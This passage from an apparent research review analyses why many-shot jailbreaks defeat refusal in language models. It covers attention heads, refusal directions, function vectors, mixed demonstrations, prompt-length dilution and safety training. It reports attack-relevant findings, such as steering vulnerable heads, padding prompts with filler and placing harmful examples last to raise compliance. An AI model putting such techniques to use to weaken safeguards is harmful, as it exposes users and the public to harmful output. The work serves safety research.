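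They found the refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method, traced it back through the earlier layers, and scored each head by how far its output at the end of the instruction pointed towards refusal. In Llama 3, 21 of the 416 heads they analysed, most of them in the first few layers, supported refusal for plain harmful requests but lost strength under attack. Another 17, mostly in the middle layers, became more active under attack.

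To test cause and effect, Yin and colleagues gave the models plain harmful requests and pushed the outputs of the vulnerable heads away from refusal. Changing eight of these heads raised compliance from near zero to 95% in Llama 3 and 82% in Llama 2. Changing about 20 random heads produced rates of only 4% and 10%. Weakened refusal can therefore produce a jailbreak without any added push to comply, though Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only in this way.

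The remaining signals are weakened, although the paper describes them as robust. The average strength of refusal-related activity in the middle layers was 56% of its normal level for harmful requests in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. These averages ignore sign, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal counts as much as one that supports it. Still, a detector that uses these activations without any training identified harmful prompts better than the models' own refusals did, which suggests that useful information about harmfulness remains.

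Yin and colleagues then divided each head's activity between the words of the harmful request and the text the attack added. Under attack, the request contributed little to the activity of either group of heads. The added text reduced the activity of the vulnerable heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the robust heads by about as much. Passive dilution could explain the request's small contribution, but it can't explain these changes because it treats the added text as inert. Harmful demonstrations may likewise suppress refusal through their content as well as their length, but the pooled results can't establish this.

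The best evidence that some heads work against each other comes from a different attack. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue a text. They located the heads whose outputs differed in ways that mattered between refused and successful versions of a prompt, then set each of these heads to zero. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often.

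Next they amplified three heads of each kind in Llama 2 7B. The table shows the attack's success rate on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | No change | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

The opposite effects of the two groups of heads look like outweighed refusal, with one group promoting refusal and the other promoting continuation. Some of this agreement is expected, because Deng and colleagues named the heads for their effect on the success rate. Amplification also takes a head far outside its normal range. A continuation head could instead raise compliance by suppressing the refusal signal in later layers, in which case refusal would be weakened rather than outweighed. Measuring the refusal direction while amplifying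 the continuation heads would distinguish the two explanations.

The important open question for the task-representation account is whether continuation heads are also function-vector heads. They might instead be induction heads, or heads that extend any text regardless of its demonstrations. Deng and colleagues used a prompt without many demonstrations, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities. Scoring the same heads with Todd and colleagues' causal score would show whether they are function-vector heads.

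He, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *JailbreakLens* that, across seven attacks on five models, jailbreaks strengthened components that favour an affirmative reply, weakened components that favour refusal, and moved the request's representation towards those of safe prompts. These changes correlated strongly with one another, so all three failures may occur at once. If they do, the useful question is how much each contributes. None of the seven attacks was many-shot. The study's "demonstration-based" category consists of fixed story-like templates, not series of example answers.

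Attention alone seems to be a poor guide to which heads matter. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that the text an attacker wraps around a harmful request consistently draws attention towards itself, but by the same amount whether or not the model complies. This is some evidence against passive dilution, under which compliance should be more likely when the request loses more attention. However, coarse attention statistics could miss a loss confined to a few heads.

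Removing carefully selected heads reduced harmful compliance in that study and left harmless behaviour mostly unchanged. Strengthening or weakening the same heads had weak and inconsistent effects, unlike the large effects in Deng and colleagues' experiment. The results of one kind of intervention on a head therefore don't reliably predict those of another, so a test on many-shot prompts should use more than one kind.

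### Traits as another possible target

Harmful demonstrations portray an assistant with a certain character, so they might change the model's character and not just its willingness to comply. Researchers can look for such a change with persona vectors, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracts them for 53 traits. For each trait, the model writes one set of replies when told to show the trait and another when told not to. The vector is the average state over the tokens of the first set minus the average over the tokens of the second.

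As researchers add demonstrations to a many-shot prompt, they could track a trait such as malice alongside the refusal direction. If malice rose while the refusal signal held steady, whatever was outweighing refusal might be a persona rather than a compliance task. Harmless questions could help distinguish the two, because a malicious persona should make the answers worse, while the task "answer whatever is asked" should leave them unchanged. Researchers would again need length-matched harmless demonstrations as a comparison, since any long dialogue might shift the measured traits.

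### The missing direct test

In 2023, Todd and colleagues warned that bad actors might inject or amplify functions that cause undesirable behaviour. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have extracted a function vector from harmful demonstrations and tested whether it makes a chat model comply, or to have removed function-vector heads while a model reads a many-shot prompt. The evidence for a compliance function vector is therefore still indirect.

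The closest result comes from Ball and colleagues, who studied 25 jailbreaks, including a few-shot template with examples of inappropriate requests and answers. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, with and without this template, and averaged the difference over many requests. Adding this average to the residual stream made the models comply with 44% to 79% of harmful requests without a jailbreak. Adding a random vector of the same length led to compliance with 0% to 19%.

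Harmful examples can therefore contribute to an internal state that makes a model comply when it is added during the processing of new requests. These new prompts are short enough to rule out dilution at that stage. But the template also contains an instruction, a cover story and a required format, so the vector can't be attributed to the demonstrations alone. Like a task vector, it doesn't identify the heads responsible. Ball and colleagues caution that attacks with many demonstrations may work quite differently.

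In their comparison of jailbreaks, the vectors from most attacks, including those without any examples, had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Subtracting the few-shot vector also stopped nearly all of the other successful attacks. Much of its effect could therefore come from a component that jailbreaks share, such as the refusal direction with its sign reversed, rather than from anything the model learned from the examples.

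The test suggested earlier, removing the refusal direction from a function vector for compliance, may therefore not be enough. Researchers would also have to remove the average of the other jailbreak vectors before checking whether the remainder still produces compliance. At a similarity of 0.5, any two of these vectors share only a quarter of their squared length, so part of the function vector could still be specific to demonstrations. Repeating the procedure with harmless demonstrations of equal length would show whether the remainder encodes compliance with harmful requests or only a general tendency to answer questions.

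## Mixing harmful and harmless demonstrations

Each demonstration in a many-shot jailbreak shows an assistant answering a harmful request. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated compliance from harmfulness by adding harmless demonstrations, in which the assistant answers an ordinary question. Both kinds of demonstration lengthen the prompt and show the assistant complying. If refusal weakens only because of prompt length or a general habit of answering, harmless demonstrations should weaken it as much as harmful ones do.

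### What the model might be counting

Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses about what determines compliance with the final request. Here Nₕ is the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b is the number of harmless ones.

| Hypothesis | Compliance depends on | Larger harmful share, same total | Harmless demonstrations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | Nₕ + N_b | No change | More compliance |
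| Harmful count | Nₕ | More compliance | No change |
| Joint count | Nₕ and N_b, with different effects | Usually more compliance | More or less compliance |

The models tested were Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, and the newer OLMo 3.1 32B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B. The prompts contained 4 to 128 demonstrations, written as earlier turns of the conversation. The final request was one of 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, and each was tested with two random draws of demonstrations. An automatic judge decided only whether the reply was a refusal, so a vague or useless answer counted as compliance. With no demonstrations, Llama complied with 33.8% of the requests, Gemma with 22.4%, OLMo with 15.7% and GPT-OSS with 10.3%.

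### The harmful share at a fixed total

For each total, Dai and Patel set the share of harmful demonstrations at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Compliance generally rose with the share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, while GPT-OSS rarely complied at any share. A chi-squared test measures how far the five compliance rates are from equal. Dai and Patel report p-values, and the table gives the chi-squared statistics those values imply. A statistic above about 14 meets their threshold for significance.

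| Total demonstrations | Llama | OLMo | Gemma | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 117 | 23 | 206 | 4 |
| 16 | 719 | 127 | 1,095 | 10 |
| 64 | 911 | 285 | about 1,060 | 30 |
| 128 | 748 | 46 | 1,059 | 162 |

These results rule out the total-count hypothesis for Llama, OLMo and Gemma. The trends seem to depend on the harmfulness of the requests, because the same trends appeared with three sources of harmless demonstrations: general chat, harmless questions that look dangerous, and harmless rewrites of the harmful requests that kept similar wording and length.

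Dai and Patel also reject the total-count hypothesis for GPT-OSS, but on weaker evidence. With the rewrites, the model's compliance did not vary significantly with the harmful share at any total, so the differences in the table could come from the length or style of the demonstrations.

Length may also explain OLMo's sharp drop at 128 demonstrations. The drop appeared with general chat and the dangerous-looking questions, where each demonstration could be up to 2,000 characters long, but not with the rewrites, where the limit was 1,500. At roughly four characters per token, 128 demonstrations of 2,000 characters are about 64,000 tokens, and their content may affect this model less in prompts that long.

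### Adding harmless demonstrations

In another experiment, they kept 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations and varied the number of harmless ones. They then fitted this formula to the results:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁·log(Nₕ + 1) + β₂·log(N_b + 1)

The coefficient β₂ gives the effect of harmless demonstrations. Adding 31 of them raises N_b + 1 from 1 to 32, so if the logarithms are natural, the odds of compliance are multiplied by 32^β₂. For Llama, β₂ is −0.178, so the odds fall to about 0.54 times their original value.

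| Model | β₂ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |

A 50% compliance rate would fall to about 35% in Llama and 33% in Gemma. In GPT-OSS, a 10% rate would rise only slightly, to about 11%, and this effect has the weakest statistical support of the three significant ones.

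This result counts against passive dilution, which predicts more compliance as the prompt grows. In the attention-share formula, harmless demonstrations increase L, the number of other tokens, but don't change m, the number of safety-relevant tokens. This is true whether m covers only the final request or also the harmful demonstrations, so passive dilution predicts weaker refusal in both cases. Distance from the final request can't explain the result either, because the harmless demonstrations came first and the harmful ones stayed next to the request.

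Llama's results with 64 demonstrations are even harder to explain by passive dilution. When 16 of the 64 were harmful, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations, even though the prompt was far longer and included examples of harmful compliance. Dilution could still occur in these models, with the content of the harmless demonstrations more than offsetting its effect. Replacing the harmless demonstrations with meaningless text of the same length would help test this.

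Dai and Patel call the fall in compliance "dilution" because the harmless demonstrations dilute the harmful ones. Passive dilution instead raises compliance by weakening refusal.

### A share or a count?

The results also give evidence about how each model combines its demonstrations. If a model adds up evidence, a harmless demonstration should make little difference, because it doesn't help distinguish an assistant that answers everything from one that refuses only harmful requests. OLMo fits this pattern, since its compliance stayed roughly constant as harmless demonstrations were added. Llama and Gemma are more consistent with an attention head that averages over the demonstrations, so that each harmless one takes attention away from the harmful ones.

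However, averaging alone does not fully explain the results. If the head's output depended only on the share of harmful demonstrations, that share should matter about as much with 4 demonstrations as with 64, but in Llama and Gemma it mattered far more with 16 or more. Less noise in longer prompts could explain part of the increase. The start-of-sequence token may also contribute, because it takes much of the head's attention when there are few demonstrations.

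The following formula combines the harmful share with the start token. It treats the head's output as a single number that equals the log-odds of compliance:

log-odds = (Nₕ·vₕ + N_b·v_b + c·v₀) / (Nₕ + N_b + c)

Here vₕ, v_b and v₀ are the pushes towards compliance from a harmful demonstration, a harmless demonstration and the start token, and the start token has the same weight as c demonstrations. The table compares Llama's results with a hand-chosen example in which vₕ = 1, v_b = −2, v₀ = −0.7 and c = 20.

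| Harmful | Harmless | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 33.8% |
| 16 | 48 | 25% | 23.3% |
| 32 | 32 | 37% | 40.8% |
| 48 | 16 | 51% | 50.8% |

A close match proves little because there are four adjustable numbers and only four results. With the same numbers, adding 31 harmless demonstrations multiplies the odds by about 0.4 instead of 0.54, which overstates the effect. The example does show that a head of this kind can make a prompt with 16 harmful demonstrations safer than one with none. A count of harmful demonstrations can do this only if harmful demonstrations themselves reduce compliance.

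Llama and Gemma comply less when a prompt mixes harmful and harmless demonstrations than when all the demonstrations are harmful, so the harmless ones must reduce compliance. The simplest task-representation account has trouble explaining this, because a mixed prompt shows the task "answer whatever is asked" at least as clearly as an all-harmful one. The models must be picking up a narrower task, perhaps "answer harmful requests". Dai and Patel suggest instead that harmless demonstrations reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. Their experiments don't distinguish these explanations, since they measured only the models' replies.

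### The last demonstrations matter most

The order of demonstrations has a large effect on compliance, which would not be expected if a head averaged them evenly or if the simple form of passive dilution were correct. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in five ways. Compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last and lowest when they came first or in the middle. Alternating or shuffling the two kinds gave rates in between. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS, order changed the rate by no more than 2 points.

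When only 16 of the 64 demonstrations were harmful, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time if the harmful ones came last. In the other orders, it complied between 22% and 32% of the time, close to its 22.4% rate without demonstrations.

A head that gives more weight to recent text could explain this, but the weight can't rise steadily through the prompt. Moving the block of 32 harmful demonstrations from the start to the middle replaced positions 1–16 with positions 33–48 and barely changed compliance. Those two ranges must have about equal influence, so the extra weight must fall on the last 16 demonstrations. Chen and colleagues' defence fits this pattern, since their single example of a refusal also worked best at the end of the prompt.

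The coefficients for harmless demonstrations may also understate their potential effect, because those demonstrations came first in the tests, where they probably had the least influence due to recency. OLMo's coefficient was close to zero, yet its compliance was about 13 points lower when the harmless demonstrations came last. That drop could come from the harmless content or just from the greater distance between the harmful demonstrations and the request. Replacing the harmless demonstrations with neutral text would distinguish between these explanations.

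### Copying the format without complying

Models also learn a format from demonstrations. To compare format with compliance, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the same opening, either a neutral label or a phrase offering help. They then checked how often replies to harmful requests began with that opening.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations, Llama copied the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals and the offer of help in 51.5%, so it had evidently learned from the demonstrations even though it refused. Gemma used the offer of help in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo was in between, and GPT-OSS nearly always gave a standard refusal without the opening.

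Label copying and compliance also respond differently to the share of harmful demonstrations. Llama copied the neutral label in 86% to 92% of replies at every share tested, while its compliance ranged from 10.5 points below its rate without demonstrations to 17 points above it. Gemma's compliance rose by 34 to 42 points, though it used the neutral label in fewer than 3% of replies.

Dai and Patel conclude that refusal in Gemma "gates whether the model attends to in-context signals at all". That goes beyond their evidence, because they did not measure attention. If Gemma's refusals always start with a stock phrase, the demonstrated opening would be missing from them even if the model represented it.

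In Llama, format and compliance don't rise and fall together, as they would if a single vector encoded "reply as the assistant in the demonstrations does." A function vector taken from harmful demonstrations would therefore probably mix at least two components. Researchers who inserted it and counted friendly openings could mistake copied format for compliance. They could reduce this risk by subtracting a second vector, taken from harmless demonstrations with the same openings, and judging compliance from the full reply.

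The effect of friendly openings on compliance varied by model. Compared with demonstrations that had no fixed opening, those that began with an offer of help raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. This counts against the idea that induction heads generally cause jailbreaks by copying an agreeable first phrase.

There is also some evidence of format learning inside a model. Anil and colleagues replaced the standard user and assistant labels with unrelated words and recorded the residual stream at those words. Over the first few exchanges, the states came to differ along the same direction that separates the real labels. The model was learning to tell the two speakers apart, which is useful for following any dialogue, harmful or not.

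Format learning may also explain a result from Kim and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B. The negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell steadily as they added demonstrations, but attack success stayed near zero for most of the demonstration counts they tested.

### Transfer to a new topic

If demonstrations build a general compliance task, their effect should carry over to topics they don't cover. It did in Anil and colleagues' deception test on Claude 2.0, but only when the demonstrations came from several other categories rather than one. Deception was a favourable case, since in most categories demonstrations from outside the category were less effective than those from inside it. Success still rose steadily with the number of outside demonstrations.

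Averaging offers a simple explanation for the advantage of variety. Suppose each demonstration contributes g + t, where g is common to all harmful compliance and t is specific to the topic. If every demonstration has the same topic, the average stays at g + t however many there are. With K equally represented topics, the topic-specific part of the average shrinks roughly as 1/√K, provided the values of t are unrelated across topics. Since g stays the same size, it makes up more of the average when the prompt is varied.

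Kim and colleagues did not find this advantage. With prompts of about 128,000 tokens, single-topic demonstrations succeeded against Llama 3.1 70B between 43% and 100% of the time, depending on the topic, compared with 85% for mixed topics. They suggest that the results may differ because they used public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new examples. Another possible reason is that their prompts also contained an adversarial instruction to comply with everything, so the demonstrations mattered less as a source of a general rule.

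One of their own results does favour variety. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, attacks with 512 different harmful demonstrations succeeded 31.1% of the time, while attacks that repeated a single harmful demonstration 512 times succeeded 0.8% of the time. The number of demonstrations alone can't explain this gap, since it was the same in both cases.

### When length matters whatever the content

The best evidence for passive dilution also comes from Kim and colleagues, who filled prompts with harmless and meaningless text. The table gives attack success at about 128,000 tokens for six models released in 2024. All these prompts included the adversarial instruction, and the "no filler" column shows the instruction's effect alone.

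| Model | No filler | Harmful demonstrations | Harmless demonstrations | Meaningless questions and answers | Meaningless prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 87% | 71% | 10% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 14% | 4% | 12% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 85% | 33% | 76% | 95% |

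Results from Llama 3.1 70B seriously challenge the task-representation account. Meaningless prose raised attack success from 3% to 95%, more than harmful demonstrations did, so something about long prompts can defeat refusal in this model without teaching it a task.

The claim that length is the main factor is much broader than the observed pattern. In Qwen 2.5 7B, real questions and answers worked far better than meaningless text, so content mattered a lot. In the other four models, filling the prompt to this length either barely changed the success rate or reduced it.

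Shorter filler did raise success in several of these models, but success fell again as the filler grew longer. With meaningless prose, success against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2% to 42% at around 16,000 tokens, then fell to 5% at 128,000. Passive dilution doesn't easily explain this uneven pattern, or why a single harmless demonstration of only a few hundred tokens raised success against Llama 3.1 70B from 3% to 83%. The demonstration must have interacted with the adversarial instruction in some other way.

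Prompts with a neutral instruction make the effect of length easier to isolate, although Kim and colleagues tested them only with harmful demonstrations. Going from about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens raised success from 4% to 78% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 10% to 92% in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the dilution formula, doubling the length at most halves the attention share, so dilution could explain such a jump only if refusal were already very close to its tipping point. It is at least as plausible that the models break down near the maximum prompt length. Testing harmless filler with the same neutral instruction would show whether the harmful demonstrations contributed.

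Newer models don't all share this weakness. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of AI agents, reports that refusal rates in some models shifted unpredictably as prompts were padded with more text, while GPT-5 refused very often and padding did not reduce its refusals.

The evidence for proportional dilution is clearer in safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (2026) compares two ways of lengthening a text from about 250 to 32,000 tokens. With harmless filler, the classifiers' detection of unsafe text fell from 76% to 25%. When the unsafe passage was repeated as the text grew, detection fell by only about 18 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the falling share of unsafe text, and a smaller part came from length itself.

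This kind of dilution doesn't explain many-shot jailbreaking well, because harmful demonstrations keep the unsafe share of the prompt high. Harmless demonstrations lower that share, yet they made Llama and Gemma more likely to refuse. A chat model may be less affected by dilution than a classifier that has to find an unsafe passage somewhere in a long text, because the request it has to judge always comes last.

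The two sets of experiments conflict less over prompt length than they first appear to. Dai and Patel's longest prompts were probably around 64,000 tokens, shorter than the prompts where Kim and colleagues saw jumps. Below about 64,000 tokens, neither study found that compliance rises steadily with prompt length.

The two studies disagree about how the content of demonstrations affects Llama 3.1 8B, which both tested. Dai and Patel found that harmful demonstrations raised its compliance and harmless ones lowered it. Kim and colleagues compared demonstrations of similar length after the adversarial instruction. Attacks with harmful demonstrations succeeded at most 10% of the time, and never with four or more demonstrations, while attacks with harmless ones reached 22%. Longer harmful demonstrations raised the success rate to as much as 30%, but it also fell as the prompt grew. A different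 adversarial instruction gave much higher rates with a few harmful demonstrations, but no successes with 16 or more. With a neutral instruction, attacks with harmful demonstrations never succeeded. The choice of requests may account for much of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues kept only 50 clearly harmful requests, after excluding those that models answered without an attack. Dai and Patel kept requests of every difficulty, and Llama complied with a third of them without any demonstrations. Harmful demonstrations alone may therefore shift this model's borderline decisions without overcoming its firmest refusals. The studies also differ in the use of the adversarial instruction. Harmful demonstrations might make its purpose more obvious, while harmless ones might make the prompt look ordinary.

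## What safety training changes and what demonstrations still change

Safety training could protect a model from many-shot jailbreaking by making the model less likely to comply at the start, which would raise the intercept of the power law, or by reducing the effect of each demonstration, which would lower the exponent.

### Training mostly raised the intercept

Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed during two ordinary kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both raised the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, so these answers were less likely at the start of the attack. Further demonstrations still lowered the negative log-likelihood at about the same rate as before. Reinforcement learning can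 also make a model's probabilities more extreme, which by itself would make unlikely answers even less likely, but a separate check suggested that this was not the main cause of the rise.

A higher intercept can still be a useful defence. Suppose the floor K is zero and the exponent is 0.25. If training raises the starting level by half, the attacker needs 1.5⁴, or about five times, as many demonstrations to reach the same negative log-likelihood. That many may not fit in the model's context window. But combining demonstrations with other jailbreaks can lower the intercept, which reduces the number of demonstrations needed by the same fourth-power relationship.

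Anil and colleagues then trained models on the attack itself. In the supervised version, they trained the model to give harmless replies to attack prompts with up to 10 demonstrations and tested it on prompts with up to 30. In the reinforcement learning version, they took a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet had this kind of training and replaced its usual safety prompts with attack prompts of up to 10 demonstrations. Both versions raised the intercept again and left the exponent almost unchanged. Neither significantly changed the floor K, although raising it would also have limited the attack.

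After enough supervised training, demonstrations of harmless replies no longer made harmless replies more likely, apparently because the model had already learned to give them. Harmful demonstrations still had a strong effect because they showed behaviour that training had made unlikely. Anil and colleagues did not rule out that a different kind of training could work better.

### A contest between two tasks

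The Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues offers one explanation for why training might change only the starting point. The law covers any number of tasks, but two are enough to model a jailbreak: complying with harmful requests and refusing them. Let ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ be the probabilities of these tasks before any demonstrations. Let P⁺ be the probability of a demonstrated answer if the task is to comply, and P⁻ its probability if the task is to refuse. The odds of the comply task start at ρ⁺/ρ⁻, and by Bayes' theorem each demonstration multiplies them by P⁺/P⁻.

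Real demonstrations overlap and vary in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues multiply the number of demonstrations n by an efficiency coefficient κ, which they estimate from the data. This gives

log-odds of the comply task = ln(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + n·κ·ln(P⁺/P⁻)

The term ln(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) is the prior log-odds, and κ·ln(P⁺/P⁻) is the evidence from each demonstration, measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. If P⁺ is 0.8, P⁻ is 0.01 and κ is 0.023, each demonstration adds about 0.1 nats. If w is the probability of the comply task after n demonstrations, the probability of the next compliant answer is

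p = w·P⁺ + (1 − w)·P⁻

If the prior odds of complying are one to a million, the prior log-odds are −13.8, and at 0.1 nats per demonstration the two tasks become equally likely after about 138 demonstrations. Training that cuts the prior odds by another factor of 1,000 lowers the log-odds by 6.9, so the attacker needs about 69 more demonstrations. Training that instead halves the evidence per demonstration doubles the number needed, to about 276. The table gives the probability of the comply task in each case.

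| Demonstrations | No further training | Prior odds cut 1,000-fold | Evidence halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% | 0.002% | 0.01% |
| 138 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 33% | 2.2% |
| 276 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% |

The two defences look equally good at 138 demonstrations. Telling them apart requires either tests with longer prompts or measurements of the negative log-likelihood at several prompt lengths.

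The results of Anil and colleagues look like a change in the prior. As long as compliance is still unlikely, cutting its odds 1,000-fold adds 6.9 to the negative log-likelihood at every number of demonstrations. In their plots for training on the attack, the negative log-likelihood ranges from roughly 250 to 310, so an extra 6.9 would look like a nearly parallel upward shift. To offset this shift, an attacker needs a fixed number of extra demonstrations under the Bayesian law, but a multiple of the original number under the power law.

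Lowering the prior would work better if the evidence from demonstrations had a limit. In the earlier formula for Claude 2.0, in which demonstrations compete with a start-of-sequence token for attention, the log-odds of compliance never exceed 1.72. If training lowered the log-odds by more than 1.72 at every prompt length, compliance would stay below 50% however many demonstrations the attacker used. But in the Bayesian law, the evidence keeps growing and eventually outweighs any prior. The published curves are not enough to tell which is right, because Claude 2.0's success rate was still rising at the longest prompts tested.

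### Does training change only the prior?

Arora and colleagues first tested this with small transformers trained on artificial text from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that generate symbols while moving between hidden states. Each process served as a task, and the models were trained on all five equally. The researchers then tried to suppress four of the processes, either by supervised fine-tuning on text from the fifth alone or by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Finally, they gave the models examples from the suppressed processes to see whether in-context learning would bring them back.

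Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the prior. Once the amount passed a threshold, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured process. Heavier training also reduced the models' ability to predict text from the suppressed processes, so it was changing their knowledge of those tasks. Preference optimisation had a broader effect and made even the favoured process harder to predict. It also changed the shape of the learning curves, and all four formulas that Arora and colleagues compared fitted those curves worse. The average error rose from about 3% of the average probability to about 8%.

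The synthetic experiments therefore support only the claim that light training changes the model's prior over tasks more than its knowledge of each task. Arora and colleagues suggest that real instruction training may also be light, because developers use far less computing power for it than for the original training.

On the seven instruction-tuned models, which had 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian law fitted about as well as the other three formulas, but all four fitted jailbreaks much worse than personality questions. The jailbreak test measured the probability of a fixed compliant opening, not whether the full reply was harmful. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Bayesian law's error was 35% of the average probability on the jailbreak test, compared with 1% to 2% on the three personality tests. For Gemma 2B, the jailbreak error was 121%. Estimates of the prior and the efficiency are therefore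 least reliable for jailbreaks, the behaviour most relevant to this report.

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The trained version (Instruct) had lower priors for unsafe behaviour than the original (Base), but with enough demonstrations the unsafe task came to dominate in both. They conclude that the training reduced the prior but did not change how easily the model learned harmful behaviour from examples.

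Their own estimates complicate that conclusion. The table gives the efficiency coefficient κ and P⁺, which is also the demonstrated answer's maximum probability in the formula. For the personality tests, P⁺ is an average over answers that show the trait and answers that reject it.

| Test | κ, Base | κ, Instruct | P⁺, Base | P⁺, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
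| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

On the jailbreak test, the efficiency more than doubled after instruction training, while the ceiling on the probability of the compliant opening fell from 0.85 to 0.39. A lower ceiling means a higher floor in the negative log-likelihood, one of the two changes that Anil and colleagues said an effective defence should produce. It is too early to credit the training with this change, because the prompts had to fit in about 8,000 tokens and the estimated ceiling may partly reflect how the formula extrapolates.

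The evidence each demonstration provides depends on the ratio P⁺/P⁻ as well as the efficiency, so although the efficiency fell by more than half on the personality tests, each demonstration did not necessarily have less effect. If we assume that P⁻ is 1 − P⁺, because these are yes/no questions, each demonstration for Machiavellianism provides about 0.07 nats in Base and about 0.4 in Instruct. The Base model's ceiling of around 0.6 is close to guessing, so it may have been learning little from these prompts. The comparison is reasonable evidence that instruction training lowers the prior for unsafe behaviour, but not that the prior is all it changes.

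### Adding demonstrations to steering

If demonstrations add to the log-odds of a behaviour, their effect should combine predictably with that of anything else that does so. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tested this by combining demonstrations with activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal state. Each vector was the difference between the model's average internal state for answers that matched a persona and its average for answers that did not. The refusal direction is also a difference of averages.

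Their model of the combined effect is

log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of demonstrations, b is the prior log-odds, m is the steering strength, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. The steering term is linear under the assumption that the model reads the persona from its state as a weighted sum. Adding m copies of the vector then changes that sum by the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

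Bigelow and colleagues assume that each demonstration adds less evidence than the one before, with demonstration n contributing in proportion to n^(−α). The total evidence from N demonstrations is then roughly proportional to N^(1−α). If α is 0.5, four times as many demonstrations provide only twice the evidence. If α is zero, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, as in the law of Arora and colleagues.

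The persona's answer becomes more likely than its opposite when the log-odds pass zero. This happens at

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

For example, if b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the crossover comes at 36 demonstrations without steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers this to 16, and subtracting 2 raises it to 64.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with yes/no questions for five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, and up to 128 demonstrations. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and observed crossover points was 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.91 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Predictions of the answer probabilities were about as accurate in Llama 3.1 70B as in the smaller models.

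These results are strong, but the test was fairly narrow. The held-out cases differed from the fitted ones only in steering strength, so the formula was not tested on a new persona. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to average behaviour, which hides differences between prompts. Very strong steering also broke the pattern and pushed answers towards chance even after many demonstrations. In at least one other model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

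### What "outweighs refusal" would mean

The task-representation account requires the effects of demonstrations and refusal to add in log-odds. If demonstrations only outweigh refusal, a fixed increase in the push toward refusal should lower the log-odds of compliance by the same amount with 5 demonstrations as with 50. If the size of that drop instead depended heavily on the number of demonstrations, the demonstrations would be changing the push toward refusal as well as competing with it.

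The results of Bigelow and colleagues fit this requirement, but their experiments did not test it on refusal. The models had to choose between "yes" and "no", and the steering vectors represented personas. The demonstrations overcame a trained preference for one answer. Repeating the experiment with the refusal direction and openly harmful requests would be a closer test.

Even then, addition could be compatible with passive dilution. If a long prompt shrank the refusal signal but left the push towards compliance unchanged, a vector added after the attention heads had read the request would still shift the log-odds by a constant. A better test would strengthen the signal of harmfulness at the request's own tokens, before the heads read it. If dilution were the cause, the added signal would also receive less attention as the prompt grew, and its effect would fade. If the demonstrations were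 only outweighing refusal, its effect should stay about the same.

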